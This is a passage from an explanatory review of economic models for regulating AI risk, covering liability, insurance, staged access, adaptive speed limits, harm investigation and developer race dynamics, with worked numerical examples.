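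The 2026 result also assumes that the regulator's beliefs are correct. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy holds back useful systems. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers are much better informed than regulators and the two largely agree about the risk.

### Staged access for attackers and defenders

More liability isn't always better, even when the liable party can pay. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs those it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. A regulator can give the bank access to a new AI model before the attacker gets it. Liability for a breach determines how hard the bank works during that time.

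The three possible policies are to withhold the AI model, release it to everybody at once, or give defenders access first. A simplified example shows how the choice depends on the value of general access. Suppose the AI model is useful for 24 months and the public gets no benefit until general release. Expected losses from breaches are 12 if everyone gets the model immediately, 5 if the bank gets a three-month head start, and 4 if it gets six months.

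| Value of general access per month | Immediate release | Three-month head start | Six-month head start | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9.6 | −2.9 | −2.2 | Withhold (0) |
| 0.3 | −4.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Six months |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 14 | Three months |
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 50 | Release at once |

The example keeps liability fixed, whereas Gans lets the regulator choose it together with the head start. Higher liability makes the bank search and repair more, but the attacker anticipates the repairs and attacks sooner, before they are complete. If the bank spends another 2 on defence and the earlier attack limits the reduction in expected harm to 1, higher liability makes the overall outcome worse, so partial liability can be best.

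A longer head start makes higher liability more useful, or at least no less useful, because the bank can do more of its work while the attacker lacks access. When the bank's initial exposure is small, a long enough head start makes full liability the best choice. But a long head start also makes other people wait to benefit from the AI model. If many people would benefit, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better. A more valuable AI model can therefore justify both earlier release and weaker liability.

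When AI progress helps both sides search faster, staged access is the best policy in more cases. The head start does not necessarily get longer, because the bank also finishes its work sooner.

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the restriction as a test that generates information before wider release. It also gives defenders a head start, to the extent that early users repair their own software. The two purposes can call for different users, because those with software to protect may not be those who will reveal how the system might cause harm.

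### Should the developer or the user pay?

Many AI accidents involve both a developer that built an unreliable system and a user who trusted it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) examines which of the two should pay when a hallucination, a confident but false answer, harms outsiders. The user might be an engineer designing a bridge or a doctor making a diagnosis.

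In the model, the user chooses between a safe activity and a profitable one that may harm others. The AI system advises on whether the profitable one is safe. It is reliable with probability p and otherwise gives an effectively random answer, so it is right with probability (1 + p)/2. The developer can spend money to raise p, but the user can't see how much it spends. The user can pay to check the system's work, which exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

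A liable user has the right incentives to check the system and to decide when to follow its advice. But the developer then has no reason to invest in accuracy, because customers can't observe the investment and won't pay more for it. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest but weakens the user's incentive to check.

Which problem is worse depends on how accurate the technology already is. Suppose the activity is worth 10 and causes harm of 40 in bad conditions, which occur half the time. A check costs 0.8 and catches 80% of hallucinations. It helps when it stops the user from acting on a hallucination that favours the risky activity. Its expected benefit is 4(1 − p), which is 1.6 at p = 0.6, twice its cost, but only 0.4 at p = 0.9, half its cost.

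De Chiara and colleagues therefore favour holding users liable only while checking is essential and liability makes users do it. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checks, they would shift liability to the developer, which can improve the technology further. A law that permanently fixes the liable party may become outdated within a few years.

During the transition, users may stop checking because the system has improved, even though checking would still be worthwhile for society. Better checking tools can also lead developers to make their systems less accurate. Developer liability may even reduce AI use, because users who care about their reputations know they will have little incentive to check and could still be embarrassed by a mistake.

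One compromise would hold the developer liable only if the user had checked the system's work. This leaves even fewer cases in which user liability is best, but a court would have to decide whether the user had checked properly. It also assumes that people can check the work. Kretschmer and colleagues doubt that they can for large systems, which produce too many outputs for people to review and may do damage before anyone can react.

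Who is liable also affects how much compensation can be paid. A self-employed engineer may own far less than the company whose software she used. De Chiara and colleagues mention a model by Hay and Spier (2005) in which it can be desirable for the manufacturer to cover whatever the user cannot pay. This helps only up to the amount the manufacturer itself can pay.

### Insurance for harm beyond a developer's assets

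Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay in advance for harm it could not afford afterwards. The developer in the earlier example has assets of 15 and could cause an accident costing 100. If it had to buy full cover at a premium equal to its expected damages, it would pay 10 without testing, 5 with basic testing and 2 with thorough testing. Adding the cost of the tests brings the totals to 10, 6 and 5, so the developer would choose thorough testing.

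This works only if the insurer can tell how much testing the developer has done. Otherwise the premium is the same whether or not the developer tests, and the developer saves money by not testing. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. The insurer would expect it and charge everyone 10. A rich developer that would have tested thoroughly for fear of a lawsuit would skip the tests once insurance was compulsory.

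Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that such insurance could work if it followed the model used for nuclear power. He would make developers of frontier AI models strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, protect everyone else from lawsuits over those accidents, cap the liability, and require insurance. The first two features reduce disputes over who was at fault and who should pay. The cap keeps the risk small enough for insurers to accept.

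Trout argues that a liability cap set well above a developer's assets and backed by insurance increases what victims can collect, because bankruptcy already limits the developer's liability. He also expects a cap far above $200 billion to reduce AI development without making it more careful.

In the testing example, he would be right about care, because a developer tests just as thoroughly with a cap of 70 as with a cap of 100. But that depends on which precautions are available. Suppose a further measure costs 1.5 and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident would do 500 of harm, the measure is worth taking, since it prevents 5 of expected harm. A developer with a cap of 100 skips it, because it would lower the developer's premium by only 1. Less development also isn't necessarily a bad result, because a system's expected harm may exceed its benefits.

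Insurance may help with the optimism that undermines liability in the 2026 model. In the release example above, an insurer that put the probability of harm at 40% would charge 18 to cover the 45 of damage to outsiders. The developer might think that price absurd, but after paying it, it could not release an untested system at a profit. Trout considers optimism especially dangerous in AI because the companies that most underestimate the risks may get ahead.

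Insurers can be too optimistic as well. If several compete, the one that most underestimates the danger offers the lowest premium and wins the business. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to gain market share and encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information. He therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for the major AI developers, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. He would also bar developers from meeting the insurance requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries, since the risk would stay within the company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

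The American nuclear industry shows what such an insurer can do. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on liability cover for accidents that harm outsiders. It sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with its customers. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry polices itself. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

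This last example is also the best evidence against relying on insurance alone. The institute's warning was taken seriously partly because a federal regulator backed it. Nuclear operators have insurance, peer inspections and strict licensing, so their safety record can't show how well insurance would work without the licensing. Trout does not claim insurance could replace regulation, and his proposal is closer to Shavell's combination of the two.

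Insurance against catastrophic AI accidents is also hard to price, because they are too rare for insurers to calculate premiums from past claims. Trout expects insurers to study how an accident might unfold instead, as nuclear insurers do. But an AI company may replace its model within months, and the same flaw can affect every customer at once, whereas a nuclear plant changes slowly and stays in one place. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies. This suggests that insurers will not offer catastrophic cover voluntarily, and Trout agrees that governments would have to require it.

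Making developers solely liable also conflicts with the advice on hallucinations, because users who can't be sued have no reason to check the system's work except to protect their reputations. This objection is minor when an AI system acts on its own, but serious when a person still makes the final decision.

Some possible harms are too large for any insurer to cover. Trout suggests that the government could cover losses beyond what private insurers can pay, as it does for terrorism and nuclear accidents. But taxpayers would then bear part of the risk, and developers would again have too little reason to be careful unless the government charged them for that risk.

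Charging developers for near misses could partly solve this problem. Trout's definition of a covered event includes accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, but the developer would pay only for the harm that occurred. A court could go further and charge for the harm that nearly happened. Suppose careless development has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 of harm, an expected harm of 10, and the developer has assets of 50. Since it can pay at most 50, its expected liability for the catastrophe is only 0.5. If the same carelessness also has a 20% chance of causing a near miss, and each near miss costs the developer all 50, its expected liability rises by 10. This works only for dangers that give some warning before a catastrophe, and it gives developers a strong reason to conceal near misses.

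## What should a regulator do when it does not know how dangerous the technology is?

Near misses give some warning, but a regulator often has to choose a regime before there have been any. To use the thresholds in the models above, it needs an estimate of h, p_r or the size of the possible harm. Such estimates are poorest when a technology is new, which is also when rules are easiest to set, because few companies and customers depend on it yet. By the time the harm is clear, the technology may be too widespread to change easily. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Leimeister and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related "pacing problem", in which innovation outstrips regulators' capacity.

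*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a forecasting study in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. In the paper's main example of fines and licensing, a regulator who estimated h at 0.85% would choose laissez-faire, while one who estimated it at 85% would choose strict licensing. With enforced safety pledges, the regulator doesn't need to estimate h, because developers have to estimate it instead.

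### Waiting for evidence

One response is to let the technology spread slowly and watch what happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology's productivity grows faster, but it may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will reveal this at a random time. Every sector using the technology then suffers damage, which increases with the technology's capabilities. Some sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others cannot.

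Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability that it is dangerous starts at 20%, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the technology when

gain in output this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

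μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a danger becomes evident (0.05 in the example), and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back to the old technology (0.5). The product of the three is 0.5% at the start and less than 0.1% after 40 years with no sign of danger. The loss if stuck covers all later years and includes the damage and the output the old technology would have produced, minus what the new one still produces.

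Adoption should be gradual because the potential damage differs between sectors. In the example, it ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Sectors with little potential damage should adopt the technology first, while the others wait for more evidence.

A technology that improves faster can justify slower adoption. Suppose the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at either 2.6% or 3.8%, with both equally productive at the start. Solving the adoption condition with Acemoglu and Lensman's other numbers gives these adoption dates.

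| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

A technology that advances faster becomes worth using sooner in the safest sectors, but riskier sectors should wait longer. As the technology advances, so does the amount of damage it could do in those sectors that they might not be able to reverse. Most of the benefits also come further in the future, so waiting a few years gives up relatively little.

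This result is very sensitive to how much weight the model gives the distant future. At the example's 4% discount rate, permanent damage counts for 71 times its first-year amount if it grows at 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8%. Much of the case for waiting therefore depends on assuming that the harm lasts forever and nobody learns to repair it. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth does justify faster adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

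### Taxes and sector limits

Private firms adopt too early because they count only the damage they bear themselves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms bear the square root of the damage they cause, so a sector that causes damage of 5 bears about 2.2. All sectors then finish adopting after about 30 years instead of 43 at the lower growth rate, and after 40 instead of 59 at the higher one.

Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Suppose AI could do 5 units of damage in social media, by spreading disinformation, and 2 units in accounting. Social media companies would bear 1.2 units of the damage in their sector, and accounting firms would bear 1.8 units in theirs. Accounting should adopt AI first because it could do less damage there, but social media companies adopt it earlier because their own losses would be smaller. Taxing all sectors at the same rate delays adoption in both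 without changing the order.

A separate tax for each sector would solve the problem, but the regulator would have to know how much damage the technology could do in each sector and how much of it firms would bear. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" instead, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date and leaves the rest unrestricted. Accounting, for example, could adopt it before social media. They prove that some limit of this kind always improves on laissez-faire when firms ignore part of the damage. Adding a uniform tax improves the outcome further because it also slows adoption in the unrestricted sectors.

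A regulator needs less information to rank sectors by danger than to tax each one correctly. It still has to decide how dangerous a sector must be to warrant a ban and when to lift that ban, and a poor choice on either could do more harm than good.

### Does waiting teach anything?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a danger becomes known over time at the same rate whether one sector or every sector uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators instead learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for fast adoption is stronger if society can reverse it.

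Suppose a technology will be in use for ten years. At full scale, it produces 10 units of benefit a year if it is safe and 30 units of harm a year if it is dangerous. At half scale, it produces half the benefit but only a quarter of the harm. Nobody can withdraw it once it is released. After four years, everyone learns whether it is safe. Its scale then rises to the maximum if it is safe and otherwise stays the same.

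The regulator can allow full release immediately, forbid any release for four years, or limit the technology to half scale for four years.

| Policy | Total if safe | Total if dangerous | Average at h = 0.02 | Average at h = 0.1 | Average at h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 100 | −300 | 92 | 60 | −20 |
| Speed limit | 80 | −75 | 77 | 64.5 | 33.5 |
| Four-year delay | 60 | 0 | 59 | 54 | 42 |

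Immediate release is best if h is below 0.08, the speed limit between 0.08 and 0.21, and delay above that. A regulator who knows only that h lies between 0.02 and 0.3 can't tell which policy is best. But within that range, the speed limit is never more than about 15 worse than the best policy, while delay can be 33 worse and immediate release 62 worse.

If the technology proves safe, the loss from caution is 20 under the speed limit and 40 under the delay. At h = 0.1, the technology is safe nine times out of ten, so even a well-chosen speed limit will usually look like a mistake afterwards.

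The speed limit does well here because halving the scale removes three quarters of the harm. If halving the scale removed only half the harm, the speed limit would always rank midway between the other two policies and would never be best.

Suppose only use can reveal the danger. A four-year delay then only postpones the risk, and its value at h = 0.1 drops from 54 to 36. The speed limit is still worth 64.5, provided use at half scale reveals the danger just as quickly. A small test release like the one Guerreiro and colleagues propose relies on the same idea. If the regulator could also withdraw a dangerous technology after four years, immediate release would be worth 78 and the speed limit 69, which illustrates Gans's point about reversibility.

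### Why a cap gives a guarantee that a tax does not

The analysis so far assumes that everyone learns the same things at the same time. In practice, a company that builds an AI system may learn much more about it than the regulator, who may not know what kind of tests the company has run. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore work out, for each possible rule, what the company could learn that would lead to the worst outcome for the public. They then choose the rule whose worst outcome is least bad.

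Suppose a firm can raise the scale of its technology, such as the size of an AI model or the number of its users, to any level L up to 1,000. Each unit of scale earns the firm 1 if the technology is safe and costs it 1 if it is dangerous. Society gains or loses the same amounts, except that a dangerous technology does a further 0.01L² of harm to outsiders. If the probability of danger is 0.25, the expected value to society is 0.5L − 0.0025L², which reaches its maximum of 25 at L = 100.

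The regulator might charge a tax of 0.6 per unit of scale or cap the scale at 100. The tax would deter a firm that doesn't know whether its technology is dangerous, because that firm expects to earn only 0.5 per unit. But suppose the firm has a test that detects 30% of dangerous technologies and never raises a false alarm. If its product passes, the firm lowers its estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 25% to 19% and expects to earn 0.62 per unit. That is more than the tax, so the firm goes all the way to 1,000. The table gives the expected value to society, leaving out tax payments because they only move money from the firm to the government.

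| What the firm learns | No rule | Tax of 0.6 per unit | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2,000 | 0 | 25 |
| The result of the weak test | −1,175 | −1,175 | 40 |
| The truth | 750 | 750 | 75 |

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the problem in the second row weak optimism. The firm has enough good news to continue, but a regulator with the same news would want it to stop. A higher tax only means the firm needs better news to continue. As long as a safe technology remains profitable after tax, the firm will go to the maximum scale if its test results are good enough. If there is no maximum, the possible loss is unlimited.

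Under the cap, society can expect at least 25 whatever the firm learns. If the firm ignored its information and always went to 100, the expected value would be exactly 25. The firm stops earlier only when it expects to lose money by continuing, and society would then lose at least as much from continuing. A tax below the cap would weaken this result, because the firm might stop to avoid the tax even when society would benefit from a larger scale.

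In the 2024 model, the best rule also includes a fixed fee for starting development, which raises revenue without affecting how far the firm goes afterwards. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale would also protect the public, but a tax that stays the same for every additional unit is weaker. A cap is the extreme case of a steeply rising tax.

When the firm knows the truth, society gets 75 under the cap instead of 750, because the regulator can't distinguish a firm with proof of safety from one with mildly encouraging evidence. The guarantee also holds only if the firm always wants at least as much development as the regulator does. It can fail for products whose benefits go mostly to customers, since the firm might then stop too early.

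A more serious limitation is that the regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger to choose the cap. In this example, the best cap is 50(1 − 2h)/h, which is 100 at h = 0.25 and 400 at h = 0.1. At h = 0.0025, a hundredth of the original estimate, it would be almost 20,000, far above the maximum scale, so the regulator would impose no limit. The method protects the public when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement about the underlying risk.

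### Limits that move with the evidence

A fixed cap makes sense only while the regulator learns nothing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both sides as learning both by scaling up the technology and by waiting. Scaling up may lock in a dangerous technology, while waiting postpones the benefits. Some side effects may become visible only with time, however many people use the technology.

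Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator uses what it knows so far to work out the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and forbids the firm to exceed that scale. The firm pays nothing for staying within the limit and may go more slowly. If new evidence lowered h from 0.25 to 0.1 in the previous example, the limit would rise from 100 to 400, ignoring the value of waiting for more evidence. If new evidence instead pointed to greater danger, the limit would stay at the scale already reached.

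The guarantee works much as it does for a fixed cap. A firm may stay below the limit so that it can still stop if bad news arrives later. A dangerous technology harms the public at least as much as it harms the firm, so the public benefits at least as much from this caution.

A speed limit also gives the regulator no reason to go back on its promise, as it was tempted to do in the model of fines and licensing. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if there are finitely many levels of scale, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with the best worst case that the regulator will always want to keep. But their model leaves out the costly research that a firm must do before it has anything to scale up, which was the source of the temptation. A firm that expects tight limits may never start that research. In a 2025 revision of *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo also claim that caps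 that change with the evidence outperform the other well-behaved rules with the same worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns.

Going slowly can also give people time to make a technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time but is less likely to do so at larger scales.

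Koh and Sanguanmoo are less enthusiastic about a complete stop than about a speed limit. In June 2026 they judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is weak evidence by itself. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, three years without a disaster would lower the probability of danger only from 20% to 18%. What researchers learned from the systems could be much stronger evidence, and a pause would have delayed it. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where to set a speed limit, who should decide or how to enforce it.

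### Who should look for the harm?

All of these policies improve with better evidence. The model of fines and licensing took the regulator's chance of finding that evidence as given, whereas in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), both the regulator and the firm choose how much effort to put into finding it.

In their model, the firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. Investigation makes success less likely, but it may reveal the harm publicly before release. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can then pay for its own investigation, fine the firm for proven harm, or ban the product. It may also try to ban a product without proof, which represents the precautionary principle in the model.

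Ideally, whichever party can investigate more cheaply, the regulator or the firm, should do most of the investigating. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that this is the regulator in aerospace, where development needs scarce talent and there are well-established methods for assessing harm. For digital platforms, they suggest it is the firm, because regulators understand the products poorly and investigating hardly slows development.

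The regulator in the model cares about consumers and ignores profits, so it tends to be too cautious. Suppose a product brings 1 in profit and is worth 1 to consumers. It is worth having if it does less than 2 in harm, but the regulator would ban it at any harm above 1. Since fines go to consumers, a large enough fine makes the regulator willing to keep a useful product on the market. Which rules lead to the right decisions depends on the expected harm.

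| Expected harm | Fines | Bans without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Any level | Make no difference |
| Between 1 and 2 | At least large enough to cover consumers' net loss | Forbidden |
| Above 2 | The whole profit | Allowed |

The regulator's investigation budget also needs a ceiling, because the prospect of collecting fines can lead it to investigate too much.

Under these rules, however, the firm never investigates. If the expected harm is below 2, the regulator allows a product of unknown harm and does not fine the firm, so an investigation could only produce evidence against the firm. If the expected harm is above 2, the regulator bans the product unless somebody establishes how harmful it is. The firm could avoid the ban by showing that the harm is small, but it would then lose its whole profit to the fine.

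To make the firm investigate, the rules have to combine the threat of a ban with a fine that leaves it some profit. Figueroa and colleagues calculate that this is not worthwhile for an expected harm of up to about 1.5. Ideally the firm would spend 34% to 40% of its resources on investigation, but the distortions needed to achieve this outweigh the benefit. At an expected harm of 1.65, it becomes better to allow bans without proof, even though the product is worth having on average. The firm then spends 38% on investigation. At 2.46, it spends 46%, and the best rules lower both the fines and the regulator's budget to make an unjustified ban a more serious threat.

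This is a reason for strict licensing that the earlier comparison with fines left out. A firm that earns nothing without evidence will produce evidence, although Figueroa and colleagues find that it may spend too much doing so. The conflict at high levels of harm depends on their assumption that the regulator gives less than full weight to profits. An agency that gave profits full weight would not need to take them away in fines, so the firm could gain by proving that its product was fairly safe.

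Competition makes each firm investigate less, because looking for harm takes time away from development. In one example, a monopolist would spend 47.5% of its resources on investigation. Two firms competing for the same market spend nothing on it when the firm that puts more into development almost always wins. When luck matters much more, each spends 31%, and the chance that at least one of them reveals the harm rises to 52%, slightly higher than with a monopolist. If AI companies expect a small lead to decide who wins, the regulator will have to do most of the investigating.

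The model also assumes that a firm can't hide what it finds. Figueroa and colleagues expect that concealment would make regulators more suspicious and more likely to ban products without proof. Firms might then investigate more to avoid such bans, or they might investigate less.

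## What changes when a disaster harms rivals and the public?

In the race model, high risk makes developers careful because a disaster destroys their own winnings. A serious AI accident could also hurt the public and ruin blameless competitors. Developers have little reason to count those losses, so competition leads them to make the wrong choice over a wider range of risk levels. In one model, even the prospect of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, including the developer responsible, does not slow the race.

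### Adding the public to the race

What follows is this reference's own extension of the short race, not a published result. Let V be what a safe developer earns per round against another safe developer. Unsafe work is still s times as fast and ends in disaster with probability p_r. A disaster now also does harm E to outsiders for each unsafe developer, expressed per round so that it is comparable with V. Two unsafe developers then earn sV(1 − p_r) each and impose an expected harm of p_r·E each. Safety is better for everyone together when V exceeds the difference between the two, which gives

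p_r > (s − 1)/(s + E/V)

Without a regulator, the harm to outsiders does not affect what developers earn. Safe development therefore still becomes risk-dominant only above 1 − 1/(3s), however large E is. With s = 1.5 and E = V, the dilemma zone widens from 0.33–0.78 to 0.20–0.78. (If a disaster does public harm equal to the whole prize, E is 1.5V, and the lower threshold is 0.17, as in the earlier discussion of pledges.)

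Full liability makes the unsafe developer pay E after a disaster. It then earns 2sV(1 − p_r) − p_r·E against a safe rival and sV(1 − p_r) − p_r·E against an unsafe one, while a safe developer earns V or nothing. Safe development is risk-dominant when

p_r > (3s − 1)/(3s + 2E/V)

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are as follows.

| Harm to outsiders, E/V | Safety is better for society above | Safety emerges unaided above | Safety emerges under full liability above |
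|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.78 | 0.017 |

Liability narrows the dilemma zone but doesn't eliminate it. At p_r = 0.3 and E = V, a developer that turns unsafe while its rival stays safe earns 1.8V after expected damages, compared with V for staying safe. The damages compensate the public but not the rival for the prize it lost. A court would have to charge 6.5 times the harm to eliminate the zone through damages alone.

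The developer also has to be able to pay the damages. A disaster in this model wipes out everything the developer has won, so the money must come from insurance or from assets it owned before the race. If it has neither, the threshold stays at 0.78.

Harm to rivals has a smaller effect. If either developer's disaster destroys the winnings of both, and we ignore harm to the public, two unsafe developers keep their winnings with probability (1 − p_r)², because both have to avoid a disaster. With s = 1.5, safety is better for the developers when p_r is above 0.18 and risk-dominant when it is above 0.71. A developer has less incentive to be unsafe when its rival's disaster can destroy its winnings too. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one would lose the prize anyway, so the added risk does not make it worse off.

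### More teams, more enmity, more information

In the model mentioned earlier, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team's chosen level of safety is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Each team's capability varies at random between 0 and µ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by choosing a lower level of safety when µ is small.

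A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful system and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when safety is µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

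If all teams have full information, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A runner-up that is behind by Δ can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by at least Δ. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winning system has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

The published formulas give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 2.

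| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk too, but it can raise it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, the least capable teams take the most risk, and adding competitors makes them less likely to win. With the importance of capability set at µ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

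In Armstrong's model ignorance is safest, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes a joint slowdown harder. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, so learning that the race is close only gives them a reason to cut back on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and resume racing if a rival abandons the slowdown, and hidden progress weakens that threat. A regulator that wants companies to disclose their progress should therefore consider whether the companies can still respond to what they learn.

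The teams in Armstrong's model are more careful when a disaster would be worse, although the paper does not discuss this. Enmity (e) measures how bad losing the race is relative to a disaster, with both compared to winning. If winning is worth 10, losing 0 and a disaster −10, then e is 0.5. If a disaster is worth −90, e falls to 0.1. For five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, this fall in e lowers the probability of disaster from 84% to 20% at µ = 0.4.

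### A loss that winner and loser share

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of a catastrophe's size. In its model, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, with probability q, obtains a safe system worth G. Otherwise the system causes a disaster and each country loses D, regardless of which one deployed it.

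Suppose q is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 100. Deploying first is worth 0.8G − 20 − 8. A country that lets its rival deploy gets no prize but still suffers the expected loss of 20. Since that loss is the same either way, deploying first is better whenever G exceeds 10. The general condition is G > I/q, which does not contain D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

The country can choose to deploy even when it knows it should expect a loss. At G = 30, it expects to lose 4 by deploying and 20 by letting its rival deploy, so it deploys. If neither country deployed, both would be better off, with a payoff of 0.

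| Loss to each country, D | Each deploys first if G exceeds | The deployer breaks even if G exceeds | The two together gain if G exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 | 510 |

Tan calls the gap between the first and second thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as D grows, because a worse catastrophe makes deployment less worthwhile without making anyone less willing to deploy. The last threshold is higher still because the deployer ignores the other country's loss.

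The race gets worse when each country trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. At D = 100, deploying first then seems to prevent 5 of expected harm, so the smallest prize that would justify deployment falls from 10 to 3.75. The more harm a country expects from a disaster, the stronger its incentive to deploy first, and at D = 200 it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

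For the same reasons, Tan doubts that a limited accident would slow the race. It might convince both countries that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect when they deploy. The accident would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

### Posting capital in advance and sharing the prize

Tan's first way to change the payoffs is a private liability that falls only on the country or company that deploys. Nobody could collect damages after a global catastrophe, so the deployer has to hand over the capital beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond.

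In Tan's formulas, the deployer loses this deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe. The deposit must therefore be 2D, or 200 in the example, to make the deployer take both countries' losses into account. The deployer's expected payment is then 40, which raises the threshold for deployment from 10 to 60. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit still helps. A deposit of 50 would raise the threshold from 10 to 22.5.

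The paper's text describes a stricter rule, under which anyone who deploys without an independent safety certificate forfeits the deposit, even if nothing goes wrong. A deposit of 40 would then be enough to deter uncertified deployment up to the same threshold, because the deployer would be certain to lose it. This makes the proposal far more practical, but it also makes liability close to licensing. The rule's effectiveness would depend on who issues the certificates and how well they can recognise an unsafe system.

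The second remedy is to share the prize. If the loser receives a fraction f of it, deploying first is better only when (1 − 2f)qG exceeds I. Sharing counts twice because it takes f away from the winner and gives it to the loser. The fraction that brings the threshold up to the social optimum is

f = (1 − q)D/(I + 2(1 − q)D)

The required share is 42% in the example and 49% at D = 1,000, and with an equal split nobody would ever gain by being first. This share depends much less on the size of the catastrophe than the deposit does. But the loser has to believe that the winner will pay, and in Tan's account the winner has just gained overwhelming power over the loser. A court could enforce a windfall clause against a company, but the same clause might be worth little between states.

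Tan also considers monitoring. A country that can verify that its rival is far from ready has no need to rush. But once the rival gets close, the same information could prompt a last-minute rush to deploy, so Tan would combine monitoring with a shared prize.

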